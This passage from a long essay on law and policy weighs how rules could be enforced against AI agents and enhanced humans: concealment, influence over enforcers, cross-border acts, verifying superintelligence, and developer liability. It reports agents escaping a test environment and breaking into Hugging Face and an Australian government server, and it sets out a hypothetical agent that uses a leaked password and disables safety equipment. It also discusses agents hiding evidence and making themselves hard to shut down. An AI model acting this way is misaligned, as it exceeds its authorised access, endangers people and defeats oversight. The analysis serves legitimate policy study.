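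Large fines can encourage concealment. An agent facing a $50 million fine would gain by spending up to $1 million to reduce its chance of being caught from 4 to 2 per cent. An agent that is good at hiding evidence might get the same reduction for much less.

### Influence over the enforcer

An agent or its principal may also be able to influence the people who investigate it. OpenAI did not pay METR or Redwood, and it gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But they worked under an agreement with OpenAI, and their investigation covered almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July. It did not assess whether the company's safeguards had worked or how good the company's own investigation was. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it could not serve as an independent judgement of OpenAI.

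Companies also lobby the governments that regulate them. Capital Brief reported that on an earlier visit to Australia, a large OpenAI delegation presented an economic plan that recommended tax breaks and cited research claiming that AI could add $115 billion a year by 2030. This is not improper, but a minister who hopes for the investment has a reason to be lenient with the company.

Governments can put pressure on one another as well. When the European Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a competition law, President Trump accused the European Union of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). European officials deciding whether to fine an American AI company can now expect a similar reaction.

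Humans exerted the influence in all these cases, but an artificial agent might do so by making itself hard to replace. Australia could take its Medicare statistics portal offline within hours of confirming the flaw because only researchers depended on it. Whatever an agent had done, a city would hesitate to suspend it if the city's hospitals relied on it to schedule every operation.

### Acts across borders

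The Medicare agent, which belonged to the American company OpenAI, entered an Australian government server. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. The broadcaster ABC reported that government sources thought this unlikely, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Even if OpenAI had broken the law, Australian police could not have searched its San Francisco offices without American help.

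Schneier observes that if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, it would have caused an international crisis. The same act can therefore lead to a company's apology or a diplomatic confrontation, depending on where the company is based. An agent could exploit this by running in a country that is on bad terms with the victims' governments and would refuse to help them.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the European Commission can cut off foreign companies' access to the European market, which gives the EU a way to enforce its rules against them. This is a serious threat to OpenAI, which wants European customers, but not to an agent that earns its money elsewhere or doesn't need money.

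### What regulators have to work with

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, puts the whole AI Office at about 145 people, with roughly 35 working on the most capable models, and says this work will probably need more than 150. AP reported that the office was adding 38 people. In October, critics were still complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

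Pay is one reason the office grows slowly. Dagens PS reports that the EU's rigid salary scales compete poorly with AI companies' pay. Britain has been more flexible. Its AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot fine anyone, said in 2025 job advertisements that most of its offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The best-paid researchers at the leading companies earn many times that.

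The AI Office has better legal access to models than its size suggests. It can demand documents, interview staff and evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as the 24th, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives the 29th. Some requests covered safety, security and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

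Using these powers still requires staff. Three investigators spent six days examining one week of one incident, with OpenAI's cooperation, and had to set many questions aside. A team of about 35 could run several such investigations at once, but would have few people left to monitor all the other models on the European market.

### What carries over to enhanced humans

Less capable people already enforce rules against more capable ones. A police officer can arrest a chess grandmaster, and a tax inspector can catch a banker who understands finance far better than the inspector does. They succeed because they can draw on the state's records, colleagues and force, and because the offender has a body, a home and a past. Most of this would also be true of an enhanced human.

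An enhanced fraudster could make her crimes harder to detect, perhaps by designing accounts too complicated for any auditor to follow. Investigators could identify her more easily than a machine because she would have a face, fingerprints and DNA. She might think quickly, but she would still have to travel, eat and sleep. She could not copy herself, although she could hire people or run artificial agents. If she fled abroad, she would need somewhere to live and a government willing to shelter her.

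She would also be much harder to make judgment-proof, because she could go to prison. If she would pay $20 million to avoid a long prison sentence, a 5 per cent chance of serving it would cancel out a gain of $1 million. To deter an agent that could lose only $3 million from seeking the same gain, the chance of losing it would have to be above one third. Prosecutors also have some choice about what to charge her with. In 1931 a jury convicted the gangster Al Capone of tax evasion after the authorities had failed for years to convict him of anything more serious.

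Influence is the most worrying of these obstacles for enhanced humans. Unlike artificial agents, they can stand for office. Those with exceptional charm or political judgement could win elections, appoint the regulators and rewrite the rules without breaking any law. If many of them held such positions, they might build the kind of institutions that Buchanan fears, which ordinary people could not understand well enough to challenge.

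### Whether anyone could verify that a superintelligence is harmless

If it is so hard to catch an agent afterwards, an enforcer might prefer to verify in advance that it is harmless. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no general procedure can do this for a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's proof of 1936 that no program can correctly say, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. It goes as follows:

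1. Suppose there were a checker that could correctly say, for any program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program P and build a second program, Q, which simulates P safely and does something harmful if P ever stops.
3. Q harms people only if P stops, so the checker's verdict on Q would reveal whether P stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve Turing's problem for every program, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

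The proof is sound, but it depends little on intelligence and applies equally to a checker for phone apps. Superintelligence is relevant because such a machine could presumably run any program, including ones like Q.

The main reply is that an enforcer only needs to check the particular system in front of it, not every possible program, and engineers can build systems to be easier to check. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Turing's result did not prevent this, because they wrote the program and the proof together. An enforcer could also refuse to permit any system whose developer had not proved it safe. This would exclude some harmless systems, but the enforcer would not need the general checker that Turing's result rules out.

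Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, which could help an enforcer regulate agents more capable than itself. A person who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that someone else's solution is correct. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to software with "proof-carrying code". The supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is safe to run, and the user's computer checks the proof. A regulator might similarly ask a very capable agent to prove that its plan is safe.

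It is difficult to state what the proof must show. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for under 10,000 lines of code, and it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Nobody has produced anything comparable for a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training. "Harm" is also much harder to define mathematically than the correct behaviour of an operating system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) defends this general approach but says that it needs a model of how the system's actions affect the world. If that model left something out, the proof could be correct and the system still dangerous. A proof that OpenAI's test environment was secure would have had to cover the shared software store, since the agents escaped through unknown flaws in it.

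It may be more realistic to prove narrower claims, such as that an agent cannot reach the internet or alter its own logs. Such proofs would make the agent's actions easier to detect, but they would not show that the agent was harmless.

### Whether the strong owe the weak an account

If humans could no longer enforce rules against a much stronger agent, it might seem pointless to say that the agent still owed them an explanation. David Hume drew a similar conclusion in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought rules of justice, such as respect for property, arise because people of roughly equal strength are better off if everyone keeps them. He then imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He wrote that we should treat them gently out of humanity but would not be under "any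 restraint of justice" towards them. He thought this was plainly our position towards animals.

A much stronger artificial agent would put humans in the position of Hume's weak creatures. Humans might be worse off than those creatures, because Hume relied on the sympathy of the strong to protect the weak, and an agent that felt nothing would have no sympathy. An enhanced human with ordinary feelings would at least have sympathy as a reason to hold back.

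Hume gives some reason for caution about who counts as powerless. He says Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to "imagine" that they stood in this relation, and led them to abandon justice and even humanity. He also observes that women, whom men in many countries treated almost as slaves, could often break up the men's alliance against them. People who cannot resist alone may be able to resist together or win allies among the strong. Humans who still controlled an agent's electricity supply would also not be powerless in Hume's sense.

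Stephen Darwall argues that the authority to make moral demands does not depend on power. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) he considers someone whose foot another person is standing on. The victim could point out that the pain is bad, which gives anyone a reason to end it. But the victim can also demand that the other person move, and in doing so claims an authority that all members of the moral community have over how others treat them. The victim has this authority even if unable to push the other person off, just as a prisoner chained in a cellar has as much right to demand release as one who could overpower the guard.

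Darwall is more convincing than Hume about what people are owed. If standing to make demands depended on strength, a kidnapper who bought stronger chains would owe his victim less. But Darwall's account applies only to agents who can recognise a demand as legitimate and hold themselves to it, because a threat alone can make people comply without obligating them. His account would cover enhanced humans, however strong, but might not cover an artificial agent that could not understand why anyone's demand should count. Animals and infants would need someone else to make demands for them.

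Being entitled to an account doesn't guarantee getting one. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane consider how to narrow this gap and distinguish two models of who is entitled to an account. The delegation model entitles those who gave an agent its power, and the participation model entitles those affected by its actions. Australians gave OpenAI no power over their Medicare portal, so their claim to an explanation is clearer under the participation model.

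Grant and Keohane also list seven ways of holding the powerful to account: superiors in a hierarchy, supervision by other institutions, control of funds, courts, markets, peers and public reputation. Some of these, such as courts, work badly against powerful states. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in supporting rebels in Nicaragua and owed compensation. The United States rejected the judgment, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid. Strong states still need trading partners and allies, though, so markets, peers and reputation can penalize them in ways a court cannot.

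The same pressures could work on a powerful agent as long as it needed something from others. Customers could leave it, suppliers could refuse to sell it computing power, and other agents could stop trading with it. They would have to act together, because a single supplier that kept selling would let the agent ignore the rest. Even a united boycott would not work against an agent that owned its own power stations and chip factories.

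## Liability of developers, deployers and users

Courts seldom have to decide how to punish an artificial agent, because they can usually make a person or company pay for the harm. Possible defendants include the developer that built the agent, the deployer (a business that puts it to work) and the user who gives it a task. One company can be all three, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

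Suppose a landlord rents an AI agent and tells it to cut the running costs of an apartment block. The agent finds a password that a heating contractor has carelessly left online, logs in to the contractor's system and turns off a ventilation fan in the boiler room to save electricity. Carbon monoxide seeps into the flat above, where it kills a dog and leaves its owner, Rosa, with brain damage. Neither the landlord nor the developer told the agent to turn off the fan, or knew that it had.

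The law treats the agent as property, so Rosa cannot sue it. She can sue the landlord, the developer or the contractor, but what she has to prove depends on the kind of claim she brings.

### Negligence

In a negligence claim, Rosa must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. The landlord owes its tenants this duty. It may have breached the duty by connecting the agent to safety equipment, ignoring the developer's warnings or failing to fit carbon monoxide alarms. But if it chose a well-tested product, followed the instructions and fitted alarms that happened to fail, it may have taken reasonable care.

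Rosa could also argue that the landlord should have watched the agent more closely, but that may be asking too much. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that agents act so quickly and so often that detailed human supervision is often impossible. If nobody could have checked every step, Rosa would do better to argue that the landlord gave the agent too much access.

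To win against the developer, Rosa must show that it could have foreseen this kind of harm and failed to take a reasonable precaution. After the Hugging Face break-in, the developer can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent using someone else's password. But Rosa would still need to know how the developer tested the agent and what the results were, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files.

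The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims in the EU still depend on each country's rules.

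California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The landlord therefore cannot defeat Rosa's claim by saying that the agent acted by itself. It can still argue that the accident was unforeseeable, that it took reasonable care or that the contractor was partly to blame for leaving the password online. If everyone was careful, Rosa will still lose her negligence claim.

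### If a caretaker had done it

Rosa's claim would be simpler if a human caretaker had carelessly turned off the fan, because the landlord, as the caretaker's employer, would have to pay under the rule of vicarious liability.

This rule is hard to extend to machines because it makes an employer pay for a wrong that someone else committed, and a program has no legal duties to break. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) argues that this works against companies, since they cannot claim that a tool acted outside the scope of its employment. But people are not automatically liable for damage their tools do. If a landlord's ladder falls on a visitor, the visitor normally has to show that somebody was careless. The landlord may therefore have made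 it harder for Rosa to win by replacing its caretaker with an AI agent.

Companies have had little success in avoiding liability by treating their software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument. It awarded the passenger damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision was therefore based on negligence, and it does not show that a careful company must pay for every mistake its software makes.

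A legal system can hold someone liable for an agent's dealings without making the agent a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of Roman slaves, who had no legal personality but often managed a fund called a *peculium*. A master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but only up to the fund's value for those the slave made while managing it.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs resemble agents that have no intentions but create risks for other people, and that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. The law already deals with actors that lack a single human intention, such as companies, either by ascribing an intention to them or by holding them to a standard of reasonable behaviour.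 In Rosa's case, the second approach suggests asking whether a reasonable caretaker would have turned off the fan. None would have, so the landlord would have to pay, as it would for a careless employee.

Comparing machines with people is harder when they make different mistakes. A fleet of driverless cars might crash half as often as human drivers but occasionally hit someone whom any human would have seen. If a court judged the car by what a reasonable driver would have done, the company would have to pay for that crash. The crashes its cars avoided would not reduce what it owed, but it would not have to pay for them either, so the rule would still reward it for making its cars safer.

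### Defective products

In a product liability claim, Rosa would argue that the agent itself was defective. American developers have often replied that software is a service or information, not a product. Some courts are now less receptive to this argument. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide.

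If the agent counts as a product, Rosa must show that it was defective. In many American states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design was available. Her expert might say that the developer could have stopped the agent from using passwords nobody had given it. The developer could reply that there was no reliable way to do this, or that the landlord had changed the agent's settings.

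The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*, injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* adds that a deployer who was not independently liable could ask the court to dismiss a claim if the developer was available and solvent.

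Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would help claimants more. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains that a claimant like Rosa would not need to prove that a better design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". If both the developer and the landlord contributed to her injury, she could recover the full amount from either. Congress has not passed either proposal.

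Rosa would have an easier claim in the European Union under its new Product Liability Directive. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It expressly includes software, whether installed on a device or supplied online. Rosa would have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

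The directive also makes these things easier to prove. If Rosa has a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If Rosa shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, but the technology is so complex that proving them is excessively difficult, the court must presume them. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions, and can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from software or updates that it still controlled. Judges must also consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning.

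However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not for purely financial losses. If an agent tricked a pensioner out of her savings, she would need another kind of claim. Unless a country has chosen otherwise, a developer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could be important for systems that their own makers do not fully understand.

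For the death of Rosa's dog, most of these claims would recover little more than the vet's bill. Liability therefore gives developers hardly any financial reason to protect tenants' pets, though it gives them a strong one to protect tenants.

### Strict liability and dangerous dogs

Strict liability applies to some especially dangerous activities. If a demolition firm's explosives injure a passer-by, the firm must pay even if its engineers did everything right. American courts usually reserve this rule for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Using an agent to manage heating bills is unlikely to qualify. Letting a powerful experimental model practise with hacking tools might be a better candidate.

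Dog owners offer a more familiar comparison, since many American states make them strictly liable for bites. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has developed a "canine framework" for AI agents with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. It classifies agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", meaning how far a responsible person controls them. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* gives an example of each combination:

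| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

The landlord's agent fits the framework's "pit bull" category because it has a clear owner and access to equipment that can kill. A single liability rule may not suit every agent. Strict liability would be sensible for agents like this one, because their owners decide what to connect them to, but it might be excessive for a chatbot that occasionally misquotes a fare. An agent in the "wolf" category has no owner to sue if it harms someone.

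Weinstock thinks such wolves could appear if agents created other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody could connect the last of them to a person. Other agents might be like stray dogs, still running after their owners had forgotten them. The comparison with wolves is imperfect because real wolves have wild parents, whereas somebody must have started the first agent in any chain. A legislature could make that person liable for all its descendants. But the rule would help victims only if investigators could trace the chain back to that person, and the problem of thin identity is that they may be unable to.

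### Criminal charges

A criminal conviction usually requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had a guilty mind. In many American states, people commit a crime if they consciously ignore a serious risk of killing or badly injuring someone. The landlord might be guilty of this if it knew the agent was tampering with safety equipment and let the agent keep running. If it did not know, a prosecution would probably fail, even if Rosa could win a negligence claim on the same facts.

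The break-in to the contractor's system raises the separate issue of intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Robert Morris was convicted, requires intentional access without authorisation. The agent entered the system without permission, but neither the landlord nor the developer meant it to. In some cases, the Act also lets victims who lose at least $5,000 sue.

Under an August 2026 decision, courts must also consider who accessed the computer. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant in its Comet browser that shops on Amazon for users. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop giving the assistant access to customers' Amazon accounts. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal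 appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents.

The Ninth Circuit held that users, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Instead, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for using the website. The court said the result might be different for an agent that acted more independently or connected to a website directly. It also left Amazon free to make other claims, such as breach of contract.

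The decision fits Rosa's case poorly because Perplexity's users asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, whereas the landlord never asked its agent to enter the contractor's system. If the agent connected to that system directly from the developer's servers, a court might find that the developer had accessed it. The decision did not remove the need to prove intent, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer did so intentionally.

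Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws over the conduct of its AI agents. According to Dickinson Wright, the group says OpenAI cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". AB 316 supports that argument, but a hacking law may still require proof of what OpenAI knew.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

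On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make hacking law easier to apply to AI. According to MeriTalk, it would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop operators and developers who broke the rules.

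The landlord knowingly ran the agent, so a court would have to decide whether the agent or the landlord must have been reckless. If it is the agent, lawyers must explain how a program can recklessly ignore a risk. Hawley had earlier described his plan as making users liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. If the landlord must have been reckless in deciding to run the agent, the rule is easier to justify but would catch fewer people.

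The rule for developers would matter more. A developer that had seen its agents use stolen passwords in tests would have reason to know what they could do, and Rosa's injury might show that its safeguards were inadequate. Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison. The severity of that penalty is also a weakness, because someone who carelessly failed to realise the danger can still have had "reason to know" of it. A fine on the company is a reasonable response to carelessness, but prison is much harder to justify unless an executive knew of the danger and ignored it.

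The bill had not become law by December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal on 18 November, alongside Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also let people sue over hacking by agents. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump, who could veto the bill, has repeatedly opposed new AI regulation, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's position as at odds with much of his own party.

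### Working out intent from conduct

Some scholars think courts do not need to determine whether an agent really has intentions. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have always used intent to decide who should bear the consequences of an act. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Similarly, American statutes allow software to form binding contracts that no human has reviewed. A company's decision to use the software for business supplies the necessary intent.

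Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind it. This would not make the agent a person. Gervais and Nay also tested whether agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated failures and whether they invented negotiating tactics that nobody had programmed. In Rosa's case, if the agent had tried three other ways to control the fan before it used the password, it would be hard to call the login an accident.

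Attributing an agent's purpose to its owner is more reasonable in contract law than in criminal law. A supplier who receives an order from a company's agent needs to know that the company will pay, whatever its managers were thinking. But even if the landlord's agent "intended" to enter the contractor's system, a jury would learn nothing from this about what the landlord intended. For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay themselves favour a limited use of recklessness and endangerment offences, which can be based on a person's decision to deploy a dangerous system.

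Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how an agent works so that they can find the human choices behind its conduct. They call their method "operational agency" and look at three features of the system:

- **Goal-directedness**, as a substitute for intent. The landlord's agent pursued lower costs by any available means.
- **Predictive processing**, as a substitute for foresight. Its records might show whether it had predicted that gas would build up.
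- **Safety architecture**, as a substitute for a standard of care. It had no rule against changing safety equipment.

Investigators would draw a graph of how the developer, the landlord, the contractor and the agent each contributed to the injury, and use it to divide the blame.

An example from Mukherjee and Chang shows why examining an AI system might help. A user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches a group of smaller agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owners cannot sue the agents. The user can say that the request was lawful and general, that they did not know about the copying and that they could not have supervised it. The developer can say that CreatorBot has many lawful uses. An examination of the system might show that the developer had trained it to collect data aggressively and had left out a copyright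 filter. Those findings would be much better evidence against the developer than the user's request would be.

An agent might foresee a danger that no human had noticed. Its records would not then show that the developer or the landlord was at fault. They would be more useful for proving that the developer could have noticed the danger by reading them.

### Paying for disasters that did not happen

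Ordinary damages do little to discourage a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than everything it owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts add punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) for the uninsurable disaster that the developer had also risked. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either.

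Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which no company or insurer could pay. The expected cost of this disaster is $1 million. Suppose there is also a 1-in-100 chance of a smaller accident whose victims the developer could compensate. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the disaster, the punitive damages *D* for the smaller accident must satisfy

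0.01 × *D* = 0.000001 × $1 trillion

which gives *D* = $100 million per accident, in addition to compensation. The developer would then have a financial reason to spend up to $1 million on preventing both.

Punitive damages for the smaller accident can help prevent the disaster only if the two have similar causes. If Rosa was injured because the agent ignored limits on its access, the same fault might let a more capable agent shut down a power grid. If she was injured because an engineer typed the wrong number into a table of fan speeds, punitive damages would encourage the developer to check its tables but would not make the disaster less likely.

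Nobody can measure a 1-in-a-million risk of something that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the damages would have to be $10 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If Rosa received $2 million in compensation, $100 million in punitive damages would be fifty times that amount.

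Weil's method also depends on small accidents happening first. If an agent behaved well until it could do enormous harm, a court would have no earlier case in which to impose the damages. The proposal is therefore more useful against carelessness that causes small accidents early than against an agent that hides its intentions.

### Insurance

A court can award Rosa $2 million, but she may never receive it if the landlord has no money. Governments deal with this problem in road accidents by requiring drivers to have insurance. Great Britain adapted this system to driverless cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to find out what went wrong with the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

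A similar rule for agents that control dangerous equipment would spare Rosa most of the arguments about fault and defects. It could also encourage precautions. If one agent in 1,000 caused a $2 million injury each year, an insurer would need to charge each owner at least $2,000 a year. The insurer could charge less if the landlord kept the agent away from the boiler room.

Insurers can set sensible premiums only if they can roughly estimate the risk. There are records of millions of car crashes, but far fewer of accidents involving AI agents. Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm involving generative AI. If a government made insurance compulsory, insurers might refuse to sell it or charge more than small businesses could afford.

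No private insurer could cover the trillion-dollar disaster Weil describes. The United States faced a smaller version of this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each operator must buy private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if damages from an accident exceed that coverage. Operators are not liable for damages above the combined total of about $16 billion. This arrangement pays victims of most conceivable accidents promptly, but because of the cap, operators do not bear the full cost of the worst ones. Weil would instead require developers to carry enough insurance to pay the punitive damages he proposes.

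### Contracts that move the bill

Developers can also use contracts to pass liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the landlord had accepted such terms, it might have to pay Rosa without being able to recover anything from the developer.

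The terms would not stop Rosa from suing the developer, because she never agreed to them. But another clause might require the landlord to reimburse the developer. The landlord would then bear the whole cost, which is a poor way to prevent accidents because the landlord could not retrain the model or inspect how it worked. The landlord should pay for its own mistakes, such as connecting the agent to the boiler room against the developer's advice, and the developer should pay for faults that only it could have found.

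The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would both make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. The EU's directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person, but it lets businesses agree how to share the cost between themselves.

### Too late or too much

Supporters of liability argue that it can prevent harm long before anyone goes to court, because companies will expect to pay for the harm their agents cause. This is their reply to the objection that a lawsuit after a catastrophe would do little for the people killed. Hawley predicted at the Senate hearing that companies would give more attention to how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable.

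This reply is convincing for accidents like Rosa's. A developer that expects a hundred such claims at $2 million each has good reason to spend several million dollars on better safeguards. The reply is much less convincing for a disaster that would leave the company unable to pay the damages. Weil's proposal narrows this gap if there are warning accidents and courts can estimate the risk. Otherwise, someone has to stop the dangerous activity before the disaster happens.

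Courts can sometimes impose safety requirements themselves. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. But a judge who grants such a request acts much like a regulator, usually without a regulator's staff or technical knowledge.

The opposite objection is that liability would discourage useful work. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy penalties would have a "chilling effect" while the United States is competing with China. It compares the Hawley-Murphy bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use one of their cars to get away. This comparison fits a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to steal, but not Rosa's landlord, who asked for lower bills and did not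 ask for the break-in that resulted. The landlord's case is closer to a car driving off and robbing a bank by itself, which would be the manufacturer's responsibility.

A more serious worry is that liability could drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led most American manufacturers to stop making it, although it saved many lives. A company that loses money on lawsuits may abandon a product even if the public gains far more from it than the victims lose. The same could happen to an AI system that diagnosed cancer in poor countries, where patients could pay very little for it.

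In 1986 Congress responded to lawsuits over vaccine injuries by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. It also restricted their right to sue manufacturers. A similar fund could protect unusually valuable AI systems. It would need to charge careless developers more than careful ones, because a flat tax would give developers no reason to improve. Most agents would not need this protection. An agent that lowers heating bills, for example, is not worth using if its earnings cannot cover compensation for the tenants it poisons.

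## Legal personhood and legal duties for artificial agents

Rosa, whose landlord's AI agent poisoned her with carbon monoxide, can sue only the people and companies behind the agent. A legislature could let her sue the agent itself by making it a legal person. It could do this without deciding whether the agent is conscious, since companies are already legal persons.

### Powers and duties that come apart

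Legal personhood is a bundle of powers and duties, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Lawmakers can grant some of these without the others. A company has all four but cannot vote or marry. A baby can inherit a house and, with an adult's help, sue a careless driver, but no court would hold her to a lease or convict her of a crime.

A ship has fewer powers than either, since it cannot own anything or sue anyone. But if it damages a harbour, the harbour's owner can ask a court to arrest it, and if the shipowner does not defend it in court, the court can sell it to pay the claim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law treats ships this way because they can do enormous damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. American courts have even treated the ship as the offender. In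 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other vessels, although the owners were innocent.

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want lawmakers to ask which obligations it is useful to give a particular AI system. They think it is pointless to look for the property that makes something a person. An agent might be able to make contracts and pay penalties without being able to vote. They are especially concerned about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, there would be no owner to sue, but a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

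Seizing the money is the more promising of these sanctions because, unlike a ship, a program is easy to copy.

### From the AI trustee to the electronic person

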